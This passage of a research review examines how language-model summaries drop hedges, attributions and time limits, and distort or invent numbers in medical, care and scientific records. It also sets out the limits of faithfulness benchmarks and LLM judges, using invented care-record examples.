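A swap test can't detect an error that affects everyone equally, such as turning every possible illness into a definite one. Small qualifying words are easy to lose, because the sentence still reads well without them. Here are three invented examples:

| Record | Summary | What the summary lost |
|---|---|---|
| "Referred for tests for possible dementia" | "Has dementia" | The hedge |
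| "Alleged to have taken money from his aunt" | "Took money from his aunt" | The attribution |
| "Aggressive at times when in pain" | "Aggressive" | The limit |

An attribution marks a claim as somebody's, and a limit restricts when, how often or to whom it applies. A summary can drop one kind of qualifier and keep or even add another. Summarizing a reaction to pain as "may be aggressive" adds a hedge but still turns the reaction into a trait. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a checklist for judging summaries, with separate questions for missing hedges, shifted attributions and altered frequencies.

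### "Possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia"

The most direct evidence about individuals comes from hospital records. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) used a program to extract 9,184 pairs from 1,200 clinical documents, each consisting of a medical condition and the phrase that qualified it, such as "possible", "likely" or "no evidence of". Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b then summarized the documents for the next clinician.

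With a plain prompt, the summaries mentioned 50% to 55% of the conditions. Of those, 38% to 42% lost the qualifying phrase and became definite statements, while only about 2% became less certain. With a second prompt that included an instruction not to turn uncertain statements into definite ones, the share of mentioned conditions that became definite fell to between 24% and 29%. But the models also mentioned more conditions with this prompt, so the share of all conditions that were turned into definite statements fell only from about a fifth to about a sixth.

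Failure to recognize hedges doesn't seem to be the main reason models drop them. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini directly how much certainty a phrase expressed, it chose the correct level out of five 78% of the time.

The 40% figure is hard to interpret, though, because 35% of the qualifying phrases were negations. Losing the "no" from "no pneumonia" would reverse the diagnosis, and models probably don't do this very often. The results aren't broken down by type of phrase. If the models mentioned negated and hedged conditions equally often, they could have dropped anywhere from 7% of the hedges (if they lost every negation) to 62% (if they lost none).

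The paper also doesn't explain its method for identifying hedges in the summaries. If the method reused the paper's original list of phrases, it would have missed "may have", which isn't on the list, and counted "may have pneumonia" as a definite diagnosis.

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure. When five models rewrote the findings sections of 800 radiology reports, only 2% to 5% of sentences changed in certainty. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether the rewritten text sounded more or less certain than the original. On single sentences, its judgments matched the average human judgment better than a typical individual's did.

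The two results may be compatible because Du and colleagues counted only conditions with a qualifying phrase, while Belem and colleagues counted every sentence. If one sentence in ten contains a hedge and a model drops 40% of the hedges, it changes 4% of the sentences. In a separate test on single radiology sentences, the models generally made 25% to 30% of the least certain sentences more certain. That is probably the better estimate for a hedge about a patient, although the models were paraphrasing the sentences or rewriting them in plain language, not summarizing them. Larger models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27% of the sentences it paraphrased, and GPT-5.4 changed 19%.

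A model's prior expectations about a person may affect which hedges it drops. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* describes a model that was given a patient's radiology report, age and medical history, and stated that the patient had a rib fracture that the report had not confirmed. The paper attributes this to the patient's demographic risk. This single case suggests that a model might drop the "possible" from "possible Parkinson's disease" more easily for Mrs Doyle, who is 83, than for a woman of 43. A researcher could test this by changing only the age in the record.

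### When people hedge out loud

When language models summarize speech, they can drop conversational hedges more than formal ones. Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, had the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2 summarize transcripts of 74 long Japanese health videos. Conversational hedges, the Japanese equivalents of phrases like "maybe" and "I wonder", fell from about 5% of the words to under 1%. Formal hedges such as "it is considered that" became slightly more common relative to the length of the text.

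Words expressing certainty also became rarer, so the summaries weren't simply more assertive. Losing some of the hedges was probably harmless, since one of the conversational ones translates as "kind of", which is often filler.

Wake and colleagues then asked another model whether each video was accurate. From the full transcripts, it flagged 63 of the 64 misleading videos, but also six of the ten accurate ones. From the summaries, it flagged only 32 of the misleading videos and fewer of the accurate ones. Because the model became less suspicious of both kinds, the drop isn't strong evidence that summaries make doubtful claims sound respectable.

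If interview summaries follow the same pattern, they will preserve a doctor's written "possible" better than a patient's spoken "I think, maybe". This could be serious for an asylum claimant who says "I think it was maybe March" and later says April. The claimant was open about a poor memory, but a summary that gives the date as "March" makes the second answer look like a contradiction. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from one small model, one language and people talking to an audience rather than an interviewer.

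### Hedges that models add

Some models make texts less certain. In Belem and colleagues' tests on radiology sentences, Llama 3.3 lowered the certainty of about 20% and raised that of about 12%. When GPT-5.4 rewrote scientific findings as news, it lowered the certainty of 31% and raised that of 15%, although the paper's main conclusion is that models tend to inflate certainty. *LLM or Human?* (2026) also cites earlier work by Tang and colleagues, in which models' summaries of medical evidence sometimes overstated the results and sometimes made them misleadingly vague.

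These results partly match those from the long chains of rewrites, where cautious texts became more certain and confident texts became less certain. In a single rewrite, however, most of the models strengthened cautious sentences more often than they weakened confident ones.

Adding a hedge can also do harm. "Mrs Doyle says she fell twice" casts doubt on falls that are entered as fact in her record, and "claims to have been detained" could seriously harm an asylum seeker whose detention is documented.

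### Very little evidence on allegations

No study seems to have measured how often summarizers drop "alleged". Apple made a related error when one of its notifications turned an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu into an arrest, but that is only one example.

Research on legal texts addresses this question only indirectly. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) tests whether models can judge statements about Korean court decisions. In one example, GPT-4o accepted a summary containing a legal opinion that the court had not adopted. In another, a small Qwen model accepted a summary that left out the lower court's reasoning. These models were checking summaries rather than writing them. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns that inaccurate output from police tools could affect charging decisions and that the tools may misrepresent dialect and colloquial speech, but it does not measure either risk.

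A similar gap in the research is how models summarize uncertainty in social work notes, which Rickman's search for invented diagnoses did not cover. The gap is serious because referrals to the Disclosure and Barring Service often contain allegations, and a model now summarizes every referral. In a fairly simple test, researchers could write three versions of each referral, in which the person is alleged to have stolen money, has admitted it or has been convicted of it, and ask readers of the summaries which version each one came from.

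### From "was" to "is"

The main study of dropped limits is about summaries of science rather than of people. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 to ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek.

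Two experts coded a text as "generalized" if its conclusions contained at least one of these:

- A generic, which is a claim about a whole category without a number or a word like "many", such as "parental warmth is protective".
- A result in the present tense, such as "surgery is associated with less cancer" where the original had "was associated".
- A recommendation, such as "the Mediterranean diet should be considered".

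A third researcher, who didn't know where each text came from, coded 100 of them again and mostly agreed (kappa was 0.79 to 0.95).

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were already generalized. The table shows how many more of the summaries were, under a simple request, a request to work step by step and a request to avoid inaccuracies:

| Model | Simple | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
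| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

The paper's headline figure of 26% to 73% covers ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek across all three prompts. The other four models were tested only with the simple prompt. Compared with the originals, Llama 2 produced 31 more generalized texts, ChatGPT-4.5 produced 21 more, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 20 more and Claude 2 produced one fewer. Newer models tended to do worse, though ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception.

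Some of the changes were substantial. One trial tested the drug dulaglutide, given once a week at one of two doses, for 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as safe and effective for such patients but left out the doses and the length of the trial.

But the headline numbers mostly measure a milder change, the switch from past to present tense. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the older models' results by type of change for eight combinations of model and prompt. In all eight, the number of summaries that became generalized equals the number that switched from past to present tense. This follows from the coding, since generics are in the present tense by definition and recommendations nearly always are. A summary could also count as generalized while keeping a hedge such as "may".

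Human experts did better. Summaries of the 100 medical articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, were not significantly more generalized than the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but odds are not probabilities. If 40% of the human summaries were generalized, the models' share would be

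$$\frac{4.85 \times 0.4/0.6}{1 + 4.85 \times 0.4/0.6} \approx 0.76$$

which is less than twice as many. Journalists might do worse than these experts, but they may still do better than models. Belem and colleagues found a change in certainty in 24% of human-written news versions of scientific findings, compared with 44% to 75% when five models rewrote the findings as news.

### Asking for accuracy

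In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, asking models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion. The result was only just significant (*p* = 0.02, with a threshold of 0.025), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved when asked.

Instructions that name the error have worked better. Du and colleagues' second prompt did this and reduced the loss of qualifying phrases in all three models. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning and original certainty of scientific findings. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, but the certainty of around 40% of the rewritten sentences still changed. That would remove the systematic distortion without making the summaries reliable, because adding a "possible" to one patient's summary doesn't correct its omission from another's. "Keep every 'possible', 'alleged' and 'at times'" is probably a better instruction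 than "be accurate", though nobody has tested this exact wording.

Findings conflict on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that removing the randomness increased changes in certainty. Both results may be right, because Belem and colleagues used different models and measured certainty rather than scope, but a council can't assume that a lower temperature will make its summaries safer.

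### Newer models

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication on late-2026 models. Seven systems researched questions and wrote reports with citations. One agent then searched the cited documents for support for each main conclusion, and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A model scored the conclusions from 1 (faithful) to 5. The table gives the share that scored 3 or more, meaning they were materially overstated, across four sets of questions.

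| System | Overstated conclusions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

Newer models haven't eliminated the problem. The ranking also differs from Peters and Chin-Yee's, in which Claude did best, so their advice to use Claude may be out of date. But these percentages aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because each report combines many documents. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, whereas a model summarizing a care record is given the whole text.

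Belem and colleagues' test on 500 academic abstracts is closer to ordinary summarizing. The five models they tested, which included GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims. The models raised certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it.

### From patients in general to one patient

Peters and Chin-Yee's results concern claims about groups, such as young people with diabetes, while the limits in a care record are mostly about time and frequency. "Mrs Doyle falls" resembles a generic because it doesn't say how often she falls, but that doesn't prove a model would write it. The results would apply to care records only if models drop limits because of a general pattern in their wording that also affects notes about individuals.

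The cause might instead be specific to science. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated generic scientific claims higher than laypeople and experts did, and suggested this may explain Peters and Chin-Yee's results. A model that prefers claims about categories won't necessarily drop "at times" from a care note about one person. The models Belem and colleagues tested also changed certainty much more often in scientific sentences (37.5% to 75%) than in radiology sentences (12.5% to 38%). Error rates measured on scientific text are therefore probably too high for summaries of individuals.

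Changing the past tense to the present could matter more in a summary of a person than in a summary of a study. If coffee did not disturb people's heartbeats in a trial, it probably still doesn't. But "she was confused in hospital" may describe a reaction to an infection that has cleared up, and changing it to "she is confused" could lead to a dementia assessment or a move into a care home.

There is little direct evidence on whether language models turn people's temporary states into lasting traits. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) studied 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had saved in its memory about users. Emotions and perceptions made up only 20% of the psychological details in these entries, while more lasting ones, such as desires and intentions, were much more common. This shows a tendency to select lasting characteristics, but not that ChatGPT presented temporary states as lasting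 ones. *MemFail* (2026), a test of AI memory systems, counts changing "sushi" to "Asian food" as an error, since the change removes a limit on a preference. For medical notes, *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found at least one "generalization" in the output of three out of six tools, but didn't record how often the error occurred.

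### Whose age disappears

A limit on a group can still matter a great deal to one person. In *LLMs Do Not See Age*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025) tested whether summaries of medical evidence include the age group the evidence is about. For each of 44 systematic reviews, which are articles that combine the available studies on a question, they gave three models the abstracts of the cited studies and asked each model to write an abstract for the whole review. The table shows the share of age descriptions in the published abstract that also appeared in the model's version.

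| Model | Children | Adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 84% | 81% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 (14B) | 97% | 78% | 98% |
| Longformer | 91% | 45% | 95% |

All three models lost the most for adults, though only Longformer, a 2020 model, had a very large gap. Perhaps writers treat adults as the default and mention their age less, much as Apple's model most often left out "white". But there were only 14 reviews of adults, and the significance tests compared the models with one another, not the age groups.

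Telling the models which age group the studies covered had mixed effects. GPT-4.1 nano kept fewer of the descriptions for adults (62%), while Qwen kept more (93%) but also added more that weren't in the published abstract. The size of that increase is unclear because the paper defines the measure as a proportion but reports values above 1 (1.14 and 2.06). The additions weren't necessarily hallucinations. A model that mentioned prisoners in a review about young smokers was scored lower because the published abstract didn't mention them, even though one of the underlying studies might have.

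Suppose a drug trial included only adults under 60, but a doctor reads in a summary that the drug is safe for "patients". The doctor might then prescribe it to an 83-year-old woman, even if the summary of her own medical record is perfect.

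## Ages, amounts and other numbers

If a summary lists five falls for Mrs Doyle in March instead of two, she would probably move up the list for a home visit. No study seems to have established that language models generally inflate or deflate numbers about people. Most researchers count how many numbers are wrong without reporting whether they were too high or too low.

### Five things that can happen to a number

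These invented examples show what a summarizer can do to a number:

| Event | Record | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | "Fell twice in March" | "Has had falls" |
| Rounded | "Is 83" | "Is about 80" |
| Replaced by a word | "Fell twice" | "Fell several times" |
| Attached to the wrong thing | "Her daughter, 55, helps her" | "Mrs Doyle, 55" |
| Changed in value | "Is 83" | "Is 87" |

Rounding is often harmless. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that people usually take round numbers as approximate, so reporting 52 as 50 is acceptable, but reporting 50 as 52 can mislead. "Several" is riskier than it looks because most readers would take it to mean more than two.

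These events are hard to separate automatically. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, built a score for numerical errors that allows for rounding by accepting any value within 5% of the original, so a summary could change an 83-year-old's age to 87 without penalty. The score uses what each number describes only to break ties, so the daughter's age could still count as a match when the summary gives it to her mother.

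### How summarizers learned to invent numbers

*Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Zhao, Cohen and Webber, 2020) examines seven kinds of quantity, including dates, percentages and sums of money, in summaries that three models of the time wrote of BBC articles. One article reported 1,440 cuts to savings rates, which became "more than 1,500" in the summary. Another mentioned that a volcano had killed more than a dozen people in 2014, and its summary reported that at least 11 people had died in a new eruption.

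The training data probably caused much of this. The models were trained on articles paired with their own opening sentences, and journalists often put facts in the opening that they don't repeat. About 55% of these sentences contained a number or date, but in the test set fewer than 16% contained one that also appeared in the rest of the article. Training on such pairs teaches a model to add figures that aren't in the text. *Probing of Quantitative Values in Abstractive Summarization Models* (2022) suggests another cause: models of that period represented the numbers in their input poorly.

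Zhao and colleagues wrote a program that chose, from several candidate summaries, the one whose numbers seemed best supported. Three volunteers compared its choices with the original summaries. All three agreed on 19 pairs of summaries and preferred the program's choice in 12 of them, but coin flips would give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. In one of the other seven pairs, the program replaced a summary that correctly gave a dead girl's age as three with one that gave it as six.

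Models can also learn to add unsupported numbers from summaries written by doctors. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 doctors' summaries, some of which included information that was not in the notes given to the model. One of the model's summaries then included an instruction to increase the diabetes drug metformin to 1,000 mg twice a day, a dose that was not in the patient's notes. When the researchers removed the unsupported details from the training summaries, hallucinations of all kinds fell from 2.60 to 1.55 per summary, and the new summary for the same patient gave no dose.

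### Copying a number and working one out

Models are fairly good at copying numbers. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) examined 91,953 abstracts rewritten by 23 model versions. For every version, at least half of the rewrites kept every numeral. Summaries would probably keep fewer numerals because, unlike rewrites, they have to leave things out.

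Results from medical tools are also mostly reassuring. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found no wrong numbers from any of its six tools, although all six left things out. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a tool got 46 of 2,160 details wrong (2%) when it recorded simulated medication histories. Nine of the errors were wrong dates of birth, and another changed a drug's strength from 145 mg to 160 mg.

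Models have more trouble when they have to work a number out. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on questions about patients' vital signs. Most models exceeded 85% accuracy when they only had to find a stated value, but some scored below 15% when they had to compare values or count how many readings met a condition. Mrs Doyle's short record states that she fell twice, so a model can copy the number. In a full care file, each fall might have its own entry, and the model would have to count them.

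This difference may explain the age errors reported in *Automated generation of discharge summaries* (Ganzinger, Kunz and colleagues, 2025). Llama 3 wrote summaries for 25 pancreatic surgery patients in Heidelberg, using data that gave their dates of birth but not their ages. A third of the summaries had the wrong age, sometimes by several years.

The wrong ages may have been mostly too low, although Ganzinger and colleagues do not report the direction of the errors. When the prompt stated the current date, the ages were off by a year at most, so Llama had probably been calculating them for the wrong year. Using too early a year would make every patient seem too young. The hospital could avoid the problem by having ordinary software calculate each age and add it to the data.

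In half of the summaries, Llama also wrongly gave the date of first diagnosis as the date when the patient first came to the clinic. The data did not include the correct date, and Llama used it properly once the researchers supplied it. In ten cases, instead of giving the number of the patient's daily bowel movements, Llama wrongly described them as pathological.

A prompt can also lead a model to make up a number. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to summarize 31 phone calls about patients with suspected heart attacks. Seven summaries included times that nobody had mentioned in the call. The prompt asked for the number of minutes since the chest pain started but included no instruction for calls that didn't give it. Wrenn and colleagues suggest asking only for times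 that the doctors discussed. They do not report whether the model made the delays too long or too short, which could matter because heart attacks need urgent treatment.

Other work from 2026 shows that numerical errors remain common in some tasks, but it does not report their direction either. *Faithful by Design* (2026) gave summaries of clinical trials an average of 2.29 out of 3 for factual accuracy and described their numerical results as often imprecise or incorrect. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) lists future dates and invented values among the main failures.

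### Do models prefer round or typical numbers?

When language models make up numbers freely, they favor some over others. In *One Size Fits None* (2026), 89% to 100% of the percentages that models recommended in investment advice were multiples of 5. Web search reduced this to between 63% and 69% for the GPT-5.4 models. But *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that models fine-tuned to follow instructions avoid round numbers when asked to pick a number, and *Benford's Curse* (2025) found that models lean toward small digits in numerical reasoning tasks. These results don't support a simple preference for round numbers, and they are weak evidence about summarizing, where a model can copy "83" from the record.

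There is better evidence that models pull numbers toward typical values, although it also comes from tasks other than summarization. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models factual questions and gave them documents with the correct number multiplied by anything from 0.1 to 10. The further the document's number was from the model's own answer, the less often the model used it. For example, GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine in one situation was 20 mg. It repeated the document's figure when that was 30 or 45 mg, but still answered 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

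An unusual dose in a patient's record may be what the next doctor needs to see, even though it is sensible to reject 300 mg as a misprint in a reference work. Wu and colleagues also found that when the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, the models still gave their own answer 4% to 7% of the time. This rate may overstate the danger for summaries of people, since a model's predictions are firmer about a well-known drug than about how many hours of care a stranger receives.

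Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, had nine models estimate lengths, distances and the durations of conversations. The estimates tended to shift toward the middle of the range, as Xu and Griffiths's equations predict, but a model that reads a value perfectly shows little or no shift. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) also found that models scoring patients on a clinical scale moved extreme cases toward the middle. A summarizer is therefore more likely to make someone look typical when it has to estimate a number, such as a symptom severity score, than when it can copy one.

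### Testing for a pull toward the typical

A researcher could test for this pull in single summaries with the kind of line that Perez and colleagues fitted to their long chains, plotting the values in the summaries against the values in the records. Suppose a model summarizes three job applications:

| Years of experience in the application | Years in the summary | Signed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | +2 |
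| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 | 26 | −4 |

The average signed error is only −0.7 years because the errors partly cancel, as they did for the middling model in the care-hours example. A study that reported just the average would not show that the model doubled the newest applicant's experience and subtracted four years from the most experienced applicant's.

The slope of the line reveals the pull. If *x* is the value in the application, *y* is the value in the summary, and a bar marks an average, the slope is

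$$w = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2} = \frac{328}{416} \approx 0.79$$

Each extra year in the application adds only about 0.79 years to the summary, compared with 1 if the model copied every number, so the differences between applicants shrink. The line is *y* = 2.3 + 0.79*x*, which puts the attractor at about 11 years.

Ma and colleagues also fit such a line to their models' estimates. Psychologists use a similar measure for people. In *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence* (2021), it ranges from 0 (no pull) to 1 (complete pull).

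A slope below 1 does not by itself prove a pull toward typical values. A model that cut every number by a fifth would have a slope of 0.8, but its line would pass through zero and it would understate everyone's experience. The researcher should also check that the attractor falls within the normal range for applicants.

The best test would be a swap test on one application, with versions that give 2, 5, 10, 20 or 30 years of experience, because the researcher would then know the source values exactly. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) explains that noisy starting values can create a false appearance of a pull toward typical values. If a program misread the years of experience in some applications, even a model that copied perfectly could seem to favor typical values.

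Ages, doses and years of experience should each have their own line, since the largest numbers would mostly determine the slope in a combined plot. The researcher should also look at the individual points. A model that copied 19 out of 20 numbers and replaced the other with a typical value would have a slope of about 0.95, which looks like a slight pull on everyone but is a large error for a few people. The plot should leave out numbers attached to the wrong person, such as when a summary gives Mrs Doyle her daughter's age, because these errors aren't a pull toward typical values.

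Dropped numbers can't appear on the plot. If the summary of the most experienced applicant had "extensive experience" instead of "26 years", the average error for the other two applicants would be +1, and the model would seem to overstate experience. A model that copied every typical number and dropped every unusual one would have a perfect slope of 1. The researcher should separately report how often the model drops a number, or replaces it with a word, at each value in the source.

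*LATTE* (2025), a study of bank clients, shows that an accuracy score can miss how much a description leaves out. In one test, only 36% of a model's descriptions included a fact about the type of business where the client spent money, but that fact was correct whenever it appeared.

Omissions in general seem to be more common than hallucinations in clinical notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites Asgari and colleagues' evaluation of 12,999 sentences, which found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. Some omissions involve important numbers, such as drug doses. In *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, one model's discharge instructions left out every change to a patient's medication, including a lower dose of a blood pressure drug.

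Llama may even have dropped the unusual values in the Heidelberg summaries. Ganzinger and colleagues included height and weight in the data only when a patient's body mass index was outside the normal range, and Llama consistently left both out.

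## Whether automatic scores and human readers catch the distortion

A council that buys a summarizer will probably look up the model's score on a public benchmark and tell staff to check each summary. It is unlikely to test the model itself by swapping genders in its records or plotting the ages in summaries against the ages in files. Most benchmarks test only for hallucinations, so they would miss much of what went wrong in the care records and life stories. Staff could in principle catch any distortion, but experiments on human readers suggest that they often won't unless they have the source open.

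### How a faithfulness score works

The basic method has three steps:

1. Split the summary into claims small enough to check one at a time.
2. Check each claim against the source, usually with another language model as the judge.
3. Report the share of claims that the source supports.

Suppose a summary of Mrs Doyle's record contains two claims, that she is 83 and that she has had a stroke. The record supports only the first, so the score is 50%.

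Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports an analysis of the summaries Google puts above its search results. About one factual claim in nine lacked support in the cited sources.

Many leaderboards instead report the share of whole summaries that contain at least one hallucination, and this gives a very different number. If each claim has a probability *q* of being unsupported, independently of the others, the probability that a summary with *n* claims contains at least one unsupported claim is

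$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If one in nine claims is hallucinated, errors are independent, and each summary makes five claims, about 45% of summaries contain at least one hallucination. A supplier could therefore describe the same system as 89% faithful, counting by claim, or as hallucinating in 45% of its summaries.

Automatic checks for these errors are older than chatbots. In 2020, Kryściński and colleagues published FactCC, a small classifier they trained on sentences with deliberate errors, such as a swapped name or number. For FRANK (2021), Pagnoni and colleagues had people sort the errors in summaries into types, such as the wrong person, the wrong circumstances or a pronoun with the wrong referent. FRANK had no type for leaving out an important fact, and most later benchmarks don't either.

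### The benchmarks in use in 2026

Since 2023, the software company Vectara has ranked models by how often they hallucinate in summaries. Each model summarizes the same set of articles, and a detector scores the summaries. Vectara keeps the articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the test. It has since moved to a harder set of articles. New models can take a while to appear in the ranking. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash among the models that had no score on the new set in May 2026.

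CodingFleet also lists a "hallucination rate" from AA-Omniscience, which tests models' factual recall without a source document. A model that guesses too readily on that test may still summarize a care record faithfully, so a buyer should ask which of the two rates a supplier is quoting.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi et al., 2025) introduced FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that uses documents of up to 32,000 tokens from fields such as medicine and law. *Thomson* (2026), which uses the benchmark, describes how three judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, score each response. The judges first decide whether the response addresses the request at all, and it passes if any one of them approves. Each judge then decides, yes or no, whether the document supports the response.

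The first stage stops a model from winning with a very short, safe answer. It is also the benchmark's closest thing to an omission check, but it is a weak one. Both the falls summary and the bridge summary would clearly address a request to summarize Mrs Doyle's record.

### Judges that disagree

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a paper from Vectara, acknowledges that trained detectors and language models acting as judges still struggle to identify hallucinations. FaithBench, a benchmark built on Vectara's leaderboard, contains summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, with the hallucinations marked by people. Even the best detectors were right only about half the time on these summaries. They would do better on ordinary summaries, since the FaithBench cases were chosen for being hard.

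A judge's mistakes matter more as models improve. Suppose a judge catches 80% of the summaries that contain a hallucination and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. If the true rate is *h*, the leaderboard will show

$$0.8h + 0.1(1-h)$$

A model that hallucinates in 5% of its summaries would score 13.5%, and about 70% of the flagged summaries would contain no hallucinations. Small gaps between good models on a leaderboard may therefore reflect the judge's biases.

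Changing the judge can also change the scores. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), the second version of FACTS Grounding kept the first version's prompts but replaced the judges, so a model's scores on the two versions aren't comparable. The researchers tested candidate judges on 320 examples. A judge that always gave the more common verdict would have been right on about 81% of them without reading any. The researchers sensibly reported each judge's performance on each verdict as well as its overall accuracy.

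FaithJudge, from the same Vectara paper, helps the judge by showing it examples of hallucinations that people have marked. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives rates from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. These are 2025 models or older, but three of them also appear in Peters and Chin-Yee's study of dropped limits, which allows a comparison:

| Model | Hallucination rate on FaithJudge | Extra generalized summaries per 100 medical abstracts |
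|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.9% | 45 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.1% | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 16.4% | 69 |

The three models are nearly tied on FaithJudge, but Llama did more than three times as badly as Claude on dropped limits. The two tests used different texts, and the GPT-4o versions may not have been identical, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Still, a buyer comparing these models by hallucination rate would have learned almost nothing about which one changes "was" to "is".

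### Two perfect scores for Mrs Doyle

The falls summary contains six claims: Mrs Doyle is 83, lives alone, has a second-floor flat, fell twice in March, cannot get in or out of the bath on her own, and turned down a care package in April. The bridge summary contains five: she is 83, cooks for herself, plays bridge on Thursdays, uses a walking frame, and gets help from her daughter with her bath on Sundays. The record supports all eleven, so both summaries score 100%.

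A scorer has to start from the record to tell them apart. Suppose a care manager, before seeing any summary, lists six facts that matter. The falls, the trouble with the bath and the suspected Parkinson's disease show a need. Her daughter's help, her cooking and her reason for refusing the care package show how she manages and what she wants.

| Measure | Falls summary | Bridge summary |
|---|---|---|
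| Claims that the record supports | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Listed facts included | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Included facts that show a need | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Signed error, against 3 of 6 in the record | +50 points | −50 points |

(A lenient scorer might credit the bridge summary with the trouble with the bath as well, since it mentions that she has help.)

The omission check in the second row shows that both summaries are poor, which the faithfulness score did not, but both get the same score. The signed error in the last row is the first measure to distinguish them. It compares the share of needs among the included facts with their share in the full list.

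Averaging can hide a bias here too, as it did for the middling model in the care-hours example. Suppose a model worked from matching records for 100 men and 100 women, and wrote a summary like the falls one for each man and like the bridge one for each woman. The average signed error would be zero, so the researcher has to compare the groups to see the bias. In Rickman's care records, where invented diagnoses were very rare, Gemma's treatment of women showed up only in this kind of comparison.

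The list is the weak point of this method. If a language model writes it, the list may omit the same facts as the summary, and the check won't detect those omissions. People who do the job should write the list or at least correct it, ideally from a copy of the record that hides the person's gender and ethnicity. They will disagree about some items. A care manager might leave out the bridge game even though Mrs Doyle would probably put it first.

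### Tests that go further

*Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025) scored AI summaries of 120 video clips separately for factuality and for completeness, meaning whether they captured every legally relevant event. For overall quality, 45 summaries rated high, 41 medium and 34 low. A low rating meant that key facts were missing or that hallucinations had drastically changed the meaning of the event. Lawyers need a completeness check because a summary of a fight could leave out the first punch and still be accurate in every sentence.

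A study of product reviews measured direction. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes work at the University of California, San Diego, that looked at whether summaries changed the sentiment of reviews. Among people who read the AI summaries, 83.7% said they would buy the product, compared with 52.3% of those who read the original reviews. A faithfulness score would not reveal a shift like that if the summaries merely selected the praise. (The 60% hallucination rate in the article's headline comes from questions about products, so it isn't a rate for summaries.)

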